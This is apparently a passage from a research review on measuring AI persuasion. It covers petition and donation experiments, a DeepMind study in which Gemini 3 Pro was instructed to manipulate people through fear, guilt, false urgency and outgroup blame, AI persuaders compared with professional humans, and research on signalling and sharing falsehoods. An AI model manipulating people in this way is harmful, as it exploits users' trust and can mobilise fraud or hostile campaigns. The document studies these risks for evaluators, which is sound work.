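| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Share of their own bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 percentage points | Not measured |
| Sent charity money to the organisation rather than an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
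| Clicks in a tedious task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

All of these effects were statistically significant, but the effect on clicking was no longer significant without the child poverty petition.

In the second experiment, the conversations raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations, which is below the 0.2 that researchers call a small effect by a common rule of thumb. But the conversations also produced about 20 extra signatures for every hundred people. An evaluator who had only the support ratings would probably have described the conversations as weakly persuasive.

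Those 20 signatures come from comparing a conversation about the petition with a conversation about something else. Nobody in the control group spent seven minutes hearing why they should sign, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect required an AI. A human volunteer might also have collected many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier randomised experiments on petitions. Their effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although the earlier results varied a great deal.

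### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second experiment compared eight strategies, most drawn from research on turning intentions into action. For each strategy, about 1,000 people talked with a model that used it.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | +23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how they would act | +21.2 |
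| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Between +16.2 and +20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between +16.2 and +20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Ask the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between +16.2 and +20.6 |
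| Impact information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | Between +16.2 and +20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and evidence about the cause | +16.2 |

With groups of this size, chance alone can produce a gap of about four points between two strategies, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. The 7.5-point gap between the top and the bottom is too large to attribute to chance alone.

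Issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, and the best approach in the *Levers* study, but it ranked last for getting people to sign. Similarly, in the first petition experiment, the issue-information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two increased signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points, respectively).

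Participants also rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, these ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support and −0.15 with the effect on signing. In the second experiment, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16. Conversations that people felt they had learned more from tended to change their views more, but did not make them more likely to sign.

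An evaluator who selected prompts by their effect on opinion might well choose issue information. They would then measure an effect on signing of 16.2 points, nearly a third less than the 23.7 the same models could achieve.

The strategies varied much less in their effect on signing than in their effect on support, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. One likely reason is that all eight included the same basic instruction to get a signature. A direct and persistent request may account for most of the effect on signing, whatever arguments accompany it. Testing this would require a condition in which the model discussed the cause without asking anyone to sign, which neither experiment included.

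### Who changed their mind and who signed

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared people who strongly supported the petition at the start with everyone else. The conversations increased signing mainly among the strong supporters and changed attitudes mainly among the others. Model B in the earlier hypothetical example followed the same pattern, since most of its extra signatures came from people whose opinions had not changed.

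The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because strong supporters were already near the top of the seven-point scale, with no room to rise, and concluded that it did not. But they had not planned the comparison before collecting the data, so it needs repeating.

The researchers suggest that changing minds and prompting action work through different mechanisms. The split between supporters and non-supporters does not by itself require that. Imagine that people sign when their support for a petition, plus the push they get from a conversation, adds up to at least 7:

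| | Support before | Support after | Push from the conversation | Total | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-supporter | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Supporter | 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Yes |

The same push changes the non-supporter's mind a little but leaves her far from signing, while it gets the supporter to sign without changing his mind at all. A single process could therefore produce attitude change in one group and action in the other. The comparison between strategies is better evidence for separate mechanisms, because the researchers randomly assigned people to strategies but could not assign who was a supporter.

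### How much a missing correlation can show

The petition study found no significant correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, it was 0.18 across the eight strategies.

A correlation calculated from so few points is very uncertain. The standard way to find its margin of error is to convert the correlation r to a quantity z that behaves more regularly:

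z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. For r = 0.05 and n = 15, z is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.29, so the range within 1.96 standard errors is −0.52 to 0.62. This corresponds to correlations from about −0.47 to 0.55. For the eight strategies, the same calculation gives correlations from about −0.60 to 0.79.

The second experiment is therefore compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relation to a strong positive one. Pooling the two experiments gives an estimate of about 0.09, with a range from −0.37 to 0.51. This makes a near-perfect positive relation between changes in attitudes and changes in signing unlikely, but a moderate relation is still possible.

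Noise also pulls the estimates towards zero. Each combination in the first experiment had only about 430 participants, so chance affected its apparent success at getting signatures. The usual approximation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation between conditions that is real. If half of the variation in signing and four fifths of the variation in attitudes were real, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.44 (0.7 × √(0.5 × 0.8)), which is within the margin of error for the first experiment.

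Those reliabilities are only illustrative, but the second experiment allows a rough estimate of one of them. A test of whether the eight strategies differed in their effect on signing gave a statistic of 22.4, where chance alone would give about 7 on average, so about a third of the variation in signing across strategies was noise. The attitude effects must have been fairly reliable too, or they could not have correlated so closely with how much people felt they had learned. Noise weakened the correlation between the attitude and signing effects, but the small number of conditions is the larger problem.

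The conditions were also similar to each other. Every model was trying hard to get a signature, and the effects of all eight strategies were within 7.5 points of each other. If the researchers had included a model that refused to persuade anyone, its effect would have been near zero on both measures, and that one data point could have produced a substantial correlation. Opinion ratings might therefore separate a weak persuader from a strong one but fail to rank several strong ones. Developers mostly need to rank strong ones, because each new model competes with a capable predecessor.

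A correlation across conditions also differs from a correlation across people. People who support a petition are surely more likely to sign it than people who oppose it, and a near-zero correlation across conditions doesn't contradict that. This hypothetical example has 100 people talking with a model under each of two prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| People who end up supporting the petition | 60 | 50 |
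| Supporters who sign | 27 (45%) | 30 (60%) |
| Non-supporters who sign | 2 (5%) | 3 (6%) |
| Total signatures | 29 | 33 |

Under both prompts, supporters are about ten times as likely to sign as non-supporters. But prompt B gets more signatures even though prompt A creates more supporters. The correlations between belief and posting in the conspiracy experiments were across people. Someone choosing between models or prompts needs the correlation across conditions, and a study can find either kind of correlation without the other.

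Comparing the strategies directly is more informative than either correlation. In two experiments, a prompt that was especially good at changing attitudes produced no more signatures than the alternatives, and in the second it produced fewer. This is enough to support the weak form of premise 3, but not the strong form.

A smaller experiment on environmental choices points the same way. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to a spoken conversation with one of four animated characters, a text chatbot or no conversation. People who talked to any of the four characters picked more sustainable products in an on-screen shopping task than people who had no conversation. Only one character, a beluga whale that described changes to its Arctic home, also significantly improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. The evidence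 is weak, because the four characters did not differ significantly from each other and participants made no real purchases.

### Google DeepMind's test in three domains

The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind covered a wider range of decisions, with Gemini 3 Pro as the persuader and one-sided flashcards for comparison. For half of the people who talked with the model, the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other half, they gave it the same hidden goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

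Participants counted as having strengthened a belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured, for instance from 40 to 20 or below. Those who started on the opposite side from the model counted if they crossed the midpoint. The table compares the flashcards with the version of the model told to manipulate. The percentages come from the study's published counts, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

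| | Belief strengthened | Changed sides | Signed or asked for advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 56% vs 47%* | 49% vs 31%* | 40% vs 34%* | 15% vs 12% |
| Finance | 49% vs 17%* | 65% vs 35%* | 20% vs 17% | 62% vs 52%* |
| Health | 59% vs 58% | 55% vs 46%* | 21% vs 20% | 11% vs 10% |

Some measure of belief changed in every domain, but actions changed in only some. Each gap has a more ordinary explanation than a disconnect between belief and behaviour, though at first the gaps look like strong evidence of one.

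In the policy experiments, the gap between signing and donating may only reflect how precisely each was measured. The version without manipulative instructions had an odds ratio of 1.25 for both actions, so the best estimate is that the model increased both to the same degree. But few people donated, which made the margin of error wider for donating (0.98 to 1.58) than for signing (1.06 to 1.48).

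In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The only measure that did not rise significantly was requests for a professional adviser. There is no strong reason to expect those requests to rise, because someone a chatbot has just convinced may see less need for advice. A behavioural test is useful only if it measures behaviour that successful persuasion should produce.

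In health, the model barely changed beliefs. It outdid the flashcards only at getting people to switch supplements, and only when instructed to manipulate. Without that instruction, it strengthened existing preferences less often than the flashcards did (50% vs 58%). Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because of safeguards on medical topics. Since the model largely failed to change either beliefs or behaviour, the health results don't show that the two are separate.

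The petition task was open only to people who ended up agreeing with the model, so a model that changed more minds would collect more signatures even if it made nobody more willing to sign. The published counts allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect.

About 69% of the flashcard group ended up on the side the flashcards favoured, assuming everyone who began there stayed. In the manipulative model's group, about 77% ended up on the model's side. About 49% of the eligible people in the flashcard group signed. If eligible people in the model's group had signed at the same rate, their larger number would still have produced around 49 of the roughly 80 extra signatures.

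On this estimate, about three fifths of the effect on signing came from belief change that the rating scale had already recorded. The rest may reflect greater willingness to act. The UK petition experiments avoid the problem by offering each participant a single petition regardless of their final rating, so they can also detect people who sign without being convinced.

The two studies also set different standards for a signature. DeepMind's participants expressed interest in signing anonymously, and the organisations behind the petitions did not exist. The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so they couldn't look the organisations up. Giving a real name and email address to a real campaign requires more commitment.

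### More manipulation without more success

The DeepMind study is most useful for distinguishing propensity from efficacy. A language model checked every response in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an outside group. When given only a goal, Gemini 3 Pro used at least one of these techniques in 8.8% of its responses. When instructed to manipulate, it did so in 30.3%.

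The extra manipulation achieved almost nothing in those conversations:

| Public policy outcome | Given only a goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses containing a manipulative technique | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Belief strengthened | 55% | 56% |
| Changed sides | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% |

None of the differences in outcomes was statistically significant. Across all three domains, the version told to manipulate did significantly better on three of the twelve outcomes, all of them measures of belief.

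Some techniques may backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested. A model might also appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

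The counts are uncertain because the AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones, where it also agreed only weakly with human experts. The contrast between 8.8% and 30.3% is more trustworthy than either figure because the same judge assessed both versions.

When the researchers replaced human participants with simulated ones, the rates rose to 22.3% and 64.5%. A developer that relied on simulated users could get a very different impression of how often its model manipulates people.

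A count of manipulative techniques therefore can't replace a measure of what people do. A developer could train a model to stop appealing to guilt and fear and report a large improvement, even though the model was still just as good at collecting signatures.

### AI against professional persuaders

Evaluators also need to know whether these effects exceed what a skilled person could achieve. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (first version June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 6,923 participants converse by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which.

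The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to some of the best debaters in the world. One group was the top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people. The 56 elite debaters in another group, including four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers could win up to £1,000. A third group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

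The AI changed attitudes more than any human group did. It beat the ordinary workers by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, the tournament winners and the canvassers by about 6, and the debaters by about 5. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, reduced its lead but did not eliminate it.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to human speed and length, limiting its messages to about 50 words and delaying each by a minute and a half. Without those limits, it wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Its advantage in changing attitudes seems to come largely from how much information it can deliver.

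This advantage might not extend to action, because facts about an issue were the least effective way to get a signature in the petition experiments. The researchers therefore ran a final experiment on donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, whose fundraising team raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, instead of giving general facts about the cause.

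In the June version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation, while the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence. In a later revision, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, which changes the AI's effect from nearly three times the canvassers' to more than three times.

Measuring only attitudes would have correctly shown that the AI outperformed the canvassers, but it would have understated the margin, since the AI changed policy attitudes less than twice as much as they did. The two comparisons used different topics and instructions, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. Still, the result shows that an AI that is better at changing attitudes can also be better at getting people to act, and that providing information can help if it concerns what the action will accomplish.

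According to the June version, the AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave larger amounts. The difference in amounts is harder to interpret, because the people who chose to donate after talking with the AI may differ from those who donated after talking with a canvasser.

Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the survey asked about, including six that were not in the instructions. Claude may have used many techniques at once, or people who enjoyed a conversation may have given it high marks for everything.

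The donation figures come from a comparison that put the canvassers at a disadvantage. Their experience is in talking with the public, but the experiment made them type. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to prevent cheating, so the canvassers could not paste in prepared answers as they might in a real text campaign. The study shows that an AI can outperform professionals in written chat, which is where chatbots operate, but not that it could do so on a doorstep.

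About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate, and could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation. The effects on attitudes had also shrunk considerably within months. This decay limits the damage from a false belief, but it doesn't undo a payment or a vote. A model that could influence people for only an hour would still be dangerous if it reached them on election day or while they had a banking app open.

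### Small acts by paid participants

A sceptic could reply that these actions require little of participants. Signing takes a minute, and a £1 bonus is money they did not have before the study. Such acts could therefore fail as proxies for serious harm, just as opinion ratings can.

The first petition experiment partly tests whether persuasion works when more money is at stake, because the researchers randomly varied the bonus between 50p and £4. The conversations increased donations by 8p on average, and by 12p among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. If the groups were equal in size, the increase was about 4p among people with smaller bonuses. That is roughly 5% of the average smaller bonus (75p), compared with 4% of the average larger bonus (£3). The effect persisted when the average bonus was four times as large, but even £4 is far less than a fraudster would want.

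The clicking task required real effort and produced the weakest result, which gives some reason to doubt that these effects would carry over to more demanding acts. However, how much an act demands can't be the only influence. In the second experiment, choosing which charity would receive 25p cost participants nothing, but the conversations changed that choice much less than they changed signing, which required people to give their names and email addresses.

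The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and some may have signed the petition to please them, a motive that can also distort opinion ratings. A general wish to be helpful can't explain the results, because the researchers also paid the control group and offered it the same petition. But only the treatment group had just heard an AI argue for signing, so a wish to please could still have affected that group more. Payment also guaranteed the model several minutes of attention, which people might not give it unpaid.

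The objection is more serious for some harms than for others. Some harms consist of many acts that each take little effort. A fake grassroots campaign needs signatures and form letters, a harassment campaign needs many people to send one message each, and a fraudulent charity can profit from small gifts. For these, signing and donating are close to the harm itself, and an increase of 10 or 20 percentage points in how many people do them would be alarming if an operator could get people into the conversation.

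The experiments provide much less evidence about harms that require a few people to do something drastic. Their causes were also respectable, such as protecting trees and feeding poor children, so supporters had little reason to hold back. Someone who sympathises with a violent movement has strong reasons not to act, including the risk of prison. A chatbot that can get someone who cares about trees to sign a petition may be unable to overcome those reasons.

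## Signalling allegiance through statements and shares

Signing a petition under one's own name also tells others where one stands, and some people speak or post mainly for that reason. Identity signalling means saying or sharing something to show others which group one belongs to. If talking to an AI made people more willing to do this, false or hostile claims could spread further without anyone believing them more. Most of the evidence on signalling comes from research that didn't involve AI.

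### What counts as a signal

People repost the same story for different reasons. Frigerio (2023), writing on the philosophy of reposting, treats sharing as a basic act that people can perform with various aims, and that need not communicate anything at all. A count of shares therefore can't reveal why people shared. The aims differ in what the sharer wants the audience to conclude:

| Act | What the sharer wants others to conclude |
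|---|---|
| Sincere report | The story is true, as I believe |
| Lie | The story is true, though I believe it is false |
| Joke | The story is funny |
| Sharing to condemn | The story is false or disgraceful |
| Identity signalling | I am one of you |

Someone can have several of these aims at once. A voter who believes a story about an opponent's corruption may post it both to inform people and to show whose side she is on. Sharing an opponent's words to condemn them can also signal loyalty, so an evaluator has to read the comment posted with a link as well as count the share. To test whether signalling played a part, an evaluator can ask whether the person would have shared the story anonymously.

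Sharing a claim one doesn't believe is not always a signal of allegiance. Suppose a party activist forwards a rumour she thinks is probably false, that the rival candidate is secretly ill. She is signalling if she wants other members to see her as loyal, but not if she only wants to damage the candidate, which she could do just as well from an anonymous account. PsyPost's *Why some people share conspiracy theories they don't even believe* gives a real example from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Members of the Boogaloo Bois, a militia group, said they did not endorse the claim that the election had been stolen and had come to "mess with the federal government". They used other people's cause for their own purposes rather than declaring loyalty to it.

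A person may also come to believe what they first said out of loyalty. Wagner-Egger (2022) describes belief in conspiracy theories as developing while people withdraw from mainstream groups and join a community of like-minded people. On the definition used here, a claim that someone first repeats as a signal, without believing it, can later be a sincere report as well. An evaluator who asked about belief only on the day of a conversation would miss this change, because the person comes to believe the claim weeks after starting to repeat it.

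An ironic post that readers take seriously is harder to classify. The author did not mean to join the group, so the post is not a signal of membership, but readers may still count the author as a supporter. For someone worried about harm, readers' conclusions matter more than the author's intent. The intent matters when working out how a model changed what people post.

### Coordinating people who already agree

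In *The evolutionary psychology of mass mobilization* (2020), the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen argued that demagogues and rumours mostly coordinate people already disposed to conflict, and seldom manipulate people who are not. Acting alone is dangerous for people disposed to conflict, so each waits until enough others seem ready.

A hypothetical man would value taking part in a large march at 10, but turning up to a small one, where the police could pick him out, would cost him 30. If p is the chance that enough other people come, his expected gain from going is:

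expected gain = 10p − 30(1 − p)

If he thinks the chance is 50%, the gain is 5 − 15 = −10, and he stays at home. If he thinks it is 80%, the gain is 8 − 6 = 2, and he goes. If dozens of his neighbours then forward an ugly rumour about the people the march is aimed at, he may think the rumour is nonsense but still take the forwarding as a sign that his neighbours are ready, which raises p. His rating of the rumour's truth would stay the same, but an evaluator could measure the change in his expectations by asking how many others he thinks will act.

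The theory's first claim is that propaganda rarely persuades people of things they weren't already inclined to believe, because people are fairly good at resisting manipulation. This looks less secure than it did in 2020, because the *Levers* and conspiracy experiments have since shown that conversations with AI can shift political attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories. Those results don't refute the rest of the theory, since a claim could persuade some people and coordinate others.

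Rumours seem to accompany mass violence. Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby (2020), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood*, draw on Donald Horowitz's review of ethnic riots across many countries. Horowitz found that unverified stories, often of murdered children or poisoned wells, played a key part in the lead-up to ethnic massacres, and that more gruesome rumours preceded worse violence. They suggest that stories about a terrifying enemy signal that the time to act is now and how much force others have in mind, rather than making people run away.

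But Horowitz studied riots, so his cases can't show how often similar rumours circulated without leading to violence. The rioters may also have believed what they heard. Someone who thinks the neighbours are poisoning the wells has a reason to attack them, whether or not the rumour helps people coordinate. Deep hatred could also produce both gruesome rumours and severe violence.

The theory also has to explain why the claims are so often false. Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby point out that real events are seldom shocking enough to seize everyone's attention at once. Events that supposedly happened in secret are also hard to disprove, and people can pass them on with a hedge such as "I don't know whether this is true but...". But true outrages can bring people together too. One of their own examples, the Los Angeles riots of 1992, followed a police beating that really happened. It is therefore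 more defensible to say that whether a claim is true matters little for bringing people together.

Absurd claims may be especially useful for signalling group membership. Endorsing something that outsiders find ridiculous or disgusting makes a person unwelcome elsewhere, which shows a commitment to the group that accepting an obvious truth would not. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini develops this idea in *The Signaling Function of Sharing Fake Stories* (2023). She argues that people who share outlandish stories need not be gullible or dishonest, because they are sometimes showing which group they belong to rather than presenting the stories as true.

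A signal of allegiance is only informative if it is hard to fake, and reposting is easy. Cardiff University's *Sharing bullshit on social media* notes that people who repost a falsehood lose some credibility but can plausibly deny having meant it. Because they can say "I only shared it", they have not cut themselves off from anybody. The signalling explanation is therefore more convincing for statements people make in their own words and under their own names than for reposts.

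The idea that matters most to an evaluator is that claims can mobilize allies and signal allegiance without anyone believing them. Marie and Petersen (2022), in *Political conspiracy theories as tools for mobilization and signaling*, propose that conspiracy theories draw allies' attention to a threat and show the speaker's devotion, but add that both functions may work best if people endorse the theories sincerely. A sincere believer is more convincing than someone who is acting. If most people who signal also come to believe, belief ratings will detect much of this signalling, though perhaps late.

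Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby present their account as a source of hypotheses and say they don't offer firm evidence for it. An evaluator doesn't need their evolutionary explanation, because the man deciding whether to march faces the same problem whether he watches his neighbours because of natural selection or his own experience.

### Why people share partisan falsehoods

*Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) related people's political feelings to what they actually shared. The researchers surveyed about 2,300 American Twitter users in the winter of 2018–19 and, with permission, collected 2.7 million of their tweets. According to *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, a Brookings summary by three of the researchers, 85,344 of the tweets linked to national news sites, and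 3,269 of those (about 4%) linked to sites with a history of publishing fake news.

The people who most disliked the opposing party shared the most fake news, and the pattern was strongest among Republicans who disliked Democrats. Political knowledge and a measure of analytical thinking were largely unrelated to sharing fake news. Dislike of the other party also predicted how much people shared from mainstream outlets. The researchers concluded that partisans look for material that makes their opponents look bad, whether or not it is true.

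They used the same idea to explain why Republicans shared more fake news than Democrats. They scored the tone of more than 500,000 headlines and found that centrist and pro-Democratic outlets wrote more negatively about Republican politicians than Democratic ones, while mainstream pro-Republican outlets were about equally negative about both. Only the pro-Republican fake news sites were consistently more negative about Democrats. Republicans who wanted to attack their opponents therefore had more reason to turn to unreliable sites. This is plausible, but the headline data can't rule out the simpler explanation that the Republicans in the sample cared less about a site's standards.

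The study is good evidence that hostility is correlated with sharing, but weaker evidence that people share stories without believing them. The researchers did not ask whether people believed the stories they posted, and someone who hates a party will readily believe bad things about it. Hostility may also not be the cause. In a survey experiment that used headlines from the 2020 US campaign, researchers varied partisan hostility directly and found no evidence that it affected the sharing of false news. A person can also post an attack to hurt an opponent, inform friends or show loyalty, and all three motives would produce the same tweets.

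Evidence about audiences bears more directly on signalling, because a signal needs someone to receive it. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, combined a field study of 1,308 Twitter users with two online experiments of 1,735 and 1,637 people. They found that believing their audience shared their politics was a key driver of people's partisan sharing. This suggests a motive beyond informing, since people who share only to inform would have more reason to address readers who don't already agree. But someone might also prefer a friendly audience to avoid an argument rather than to prove loyalty.

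Some people spread hostile stories about every party, including their own. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, studied such people in eight US surveys with 10,921 respondents in total. They measured the wish to tear down the existing order by asking respondents whether they agreed with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Most disagreed, and the average score in one broad sample was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

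In five of the surveys, respondents read real rumours about politicians of both parties and rated separately whether each was true and whether they might share it. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on the need for chaos rated their willingness to share about 10 points higher out of 100, and their belief about 7 points higher. These differences ranged across the surveys from 4 to 19 points for sharing and from 2 to 15 for belief, so the gap between the averages is not very reliable.

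In one survey, respondents picked the rumours they most wanted to share and rated four possible motives. People with a high need for chaos were more likely to say that a rumour would help mobilise others against groups they disliked, or that it would amuse their friends. They were slightly less likely to say they chose it because it came closest to the truth. Each association was only three or four points out of 100 per standard deviation in need for chaos. Still, a habit of agreeing with everything can't explain them, because it would have raised the rating for truth as well. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* reports that a separate team, led by Christina Farhart, also found that people who wanted to disrupt the system were more inclined to share conspiracy theories.

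This is some of the best evidence that people share claims for reasons other than belief, but it is mostly not evidence of identity signalling, since a Republican who spreads damaging rumours about Republicans is not showing loyalty to the party.

In the same surveys, Petersen and colleagues found that people's party mattered more for their private belief in rumours than for sharing them. This counts against a simple signalling account, because if people shared rumours mainly to show party loyalty, party should matter more for sharing. In the 2019 headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, party did matter more for sharing. The two studies used different material and scales, and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflict.

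### When an audience discourages sharing

Sharing a falsehood can also damage a person's standing. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, measured the damage in experiments with American participants. In the first, 1,040 people saw stories from a made-up news outlet or acquaintance and rated how much they trusted the source on a seven-point scale. Adding one fake story to three real ones lowered trust by 0.98 points, while adding one real story to three fake ones raised it by only 0.30. Trust fell almost as much (0.95 points) even when the stories were political and favoured the reader's own side.

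Another experiment tested whether people take this into account. The researchers showed 469 social media users a dozen fake stories and asked how much money they would want for their contacts to see each one. They randomly told some people that the story would come from their own account and others that it would come from an anonymous one. The contacts would see the story either way, so worry about misleading them could not explain a difference between the groups.

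People wanted more money to share a story under their own names, even when it favoured their party. About two thirds of answers asked for at least $10. Altay and colleagues repeated the experiment with 142 people and stories about COVID-19, and found that anonymity made more difference for fake stories than for real ones. The payments were hypothetical, and people may also feel guiltier about posting a falsehood themselves than about letting someone else do it. Still, the results suggest that an audience makes most people less willing to spread falsehoods.

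However, 9.3% of participants would have shared every fake story from their own accounts without payment, and this group gave 37.4% of all the answers that asked for no payment. They may have believed the stories, not cared what others thought, or expected people who liked the stories to respect them more.

Whether reputation encourages or discourages sharing probably depends on what people want a reputation for. In a mathematical model by Sisak and Denter (2024), people may share news to look good at telling true stories from false ones or to display their worldview. Either motive can lead them to share fake news more often than factual news, but the two produce different patterns of sharing. In the model in *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026), fake news spreads further when people care about their reputation than when they care about accuracy. People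 can also face social penalties for not sharing fake news. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the subject describes how groups expect their members to follow explicit or unspoken rules in return for the benefits of belonging.

These opposite pressures can cancel out in an average. Suppose a group of 100 people contains 80 cautious people and 20 committed partisans, and 30% of each would share a false story anonymously. When their names are attached, willingness falls to 20% among the cautious people and rises to 70% among the partisans. The overall rate is (0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 70%) = 30%, the same as before. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that attaching names made no difference, and would miss that the people most likely to join a hostile campaign had become more than twice as willing to share.

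### When a stated belief is itself a signal

A person who rates an opinion is also making a statement to someone, even if only to a researcher. Expressive responding means giving a survey answer to show loyalty instead of to report a belief. If it is common, the belief scores in persuasion evaluations already reflect some signalling.

*Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (Schaffner and Luks, 2018) reports a survey of nearly 1,400 American adults, conducted days after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when the size of his crowd had become a political dispute. Respondents saw two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's inauguration and one of Barack Obama's in 2009, which had a visibly larger crowd. Schaffner and Luks asked half of them which photograph was from which event. About four in ten Trump voters got it wrong, compared with 8% of Hillary Clinton's voters. These could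 have been honest mistakes, because someone who didn't recognise the pictures might guess that the fuller one was Trump's.

The other half only had to say which photograph contained more people. Most Trump voters answered correctly, but 15% chose the emptier photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. The difference is hard to attribute to ignorance, since respondents could see the answer. Most of those who chose the emptier photograph were probably showing support for Trump or trying to annoy the researchers, although a few may have suspected a trick.

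Paying people to be right is a more general way to look for expressive responding. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked factual questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently, such as how the economy had performed under a particular president. In their first experiment, each correct answer improved some participants' chances of winning a $200 gift card, which reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 55%. In the second, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap by about 60%, and adding a smaller payment for "don't know" brought the total reduction to about 80%.

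A simple calculation shows what such payments can detect. Suppose a question has two answers, one of which flatters the respondent's party. She thinks that answer has a chance p of being correct and gets pleasure worth v from giving it. If a correct answer earns m, she will give the flattering answer when:

v + pm > (1 − p)m, which means v > (1 − 2p)m

Suppose she gives the flattering answer a 20% chance of being right and enjoys giving it as much as receiving 10 cents. Without payment, she gives it. If a correct answer pays $1, she would give the flattering answer only if she enjoyed it more than receiving (1 − 0.4) × $1 = 60 cents, so she answers honestly. If a correct answer pays 10 cents, the threshold is only 6 cents, and she still gives the flattering answer. A study that offers small payments can therefore miss expressive responding, especially among people who care a lot about their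 side.

If she has no idea and puts the chance at 50%, the threshold is zero however large the payment, so she always chooses the flattering answer over the other one. The flattering answer is worth 60 cents to her (50 cents in expected winnings and 10 in pleasure), so she will say "don't know" only if that pays more than 60 cents. This helps to explain why paying for "don't know" closed more of the gap in Bullock and colleagues' experiment. Much of the apparent disagreement between the parties seems to have come from people who had no firm belief and guessed in their party's favor.

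Other researchers have found very little expressive responding. *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (Berinsky, 2018) reports several experiments designed to reduce it, some on Republicans who said that Obama was a Muslim and others on Democrats who said that officials knew about the 11 September 2001 attacks in advance. None reduced these answers much. *The Big Lie* (Fahey, 2023) reports attempts to get Republicans and independents to answer more accurately about fraud in the 2020 election and about COVID-19. The attempts failed, and in some cases people endorsed the false claims more.

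The findings may conflict because the questions differed. Few people remember past unemployment figures, so party loyalty can influence their answers. Many partisans had heard for months or years that the 2020 election was stolen, and had probably formed a view. If this explanation is right, expressive responding should be greatest on unfamiliar factual questions and smallest on the well-known conspiracy theories that worry evaluators most.

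Paying people for correct answers can make insincere answers look more or less common than they are. A man who sincerely believes the election was stolen may say it was fair because he expects the researchers to pay for that answer. Payment might also make people think harder and reach a better belief, rather than report their old one more honestly. But someone who distrusts the researchers may keep giving an insincere answer because he doesn't expect them to pay for the one he thinks is true. And researchers can't pay for the correct answer to a question of opinion, such as whether a tax is fair, so they can't use this method for most of the statements in studies like *Levers*.

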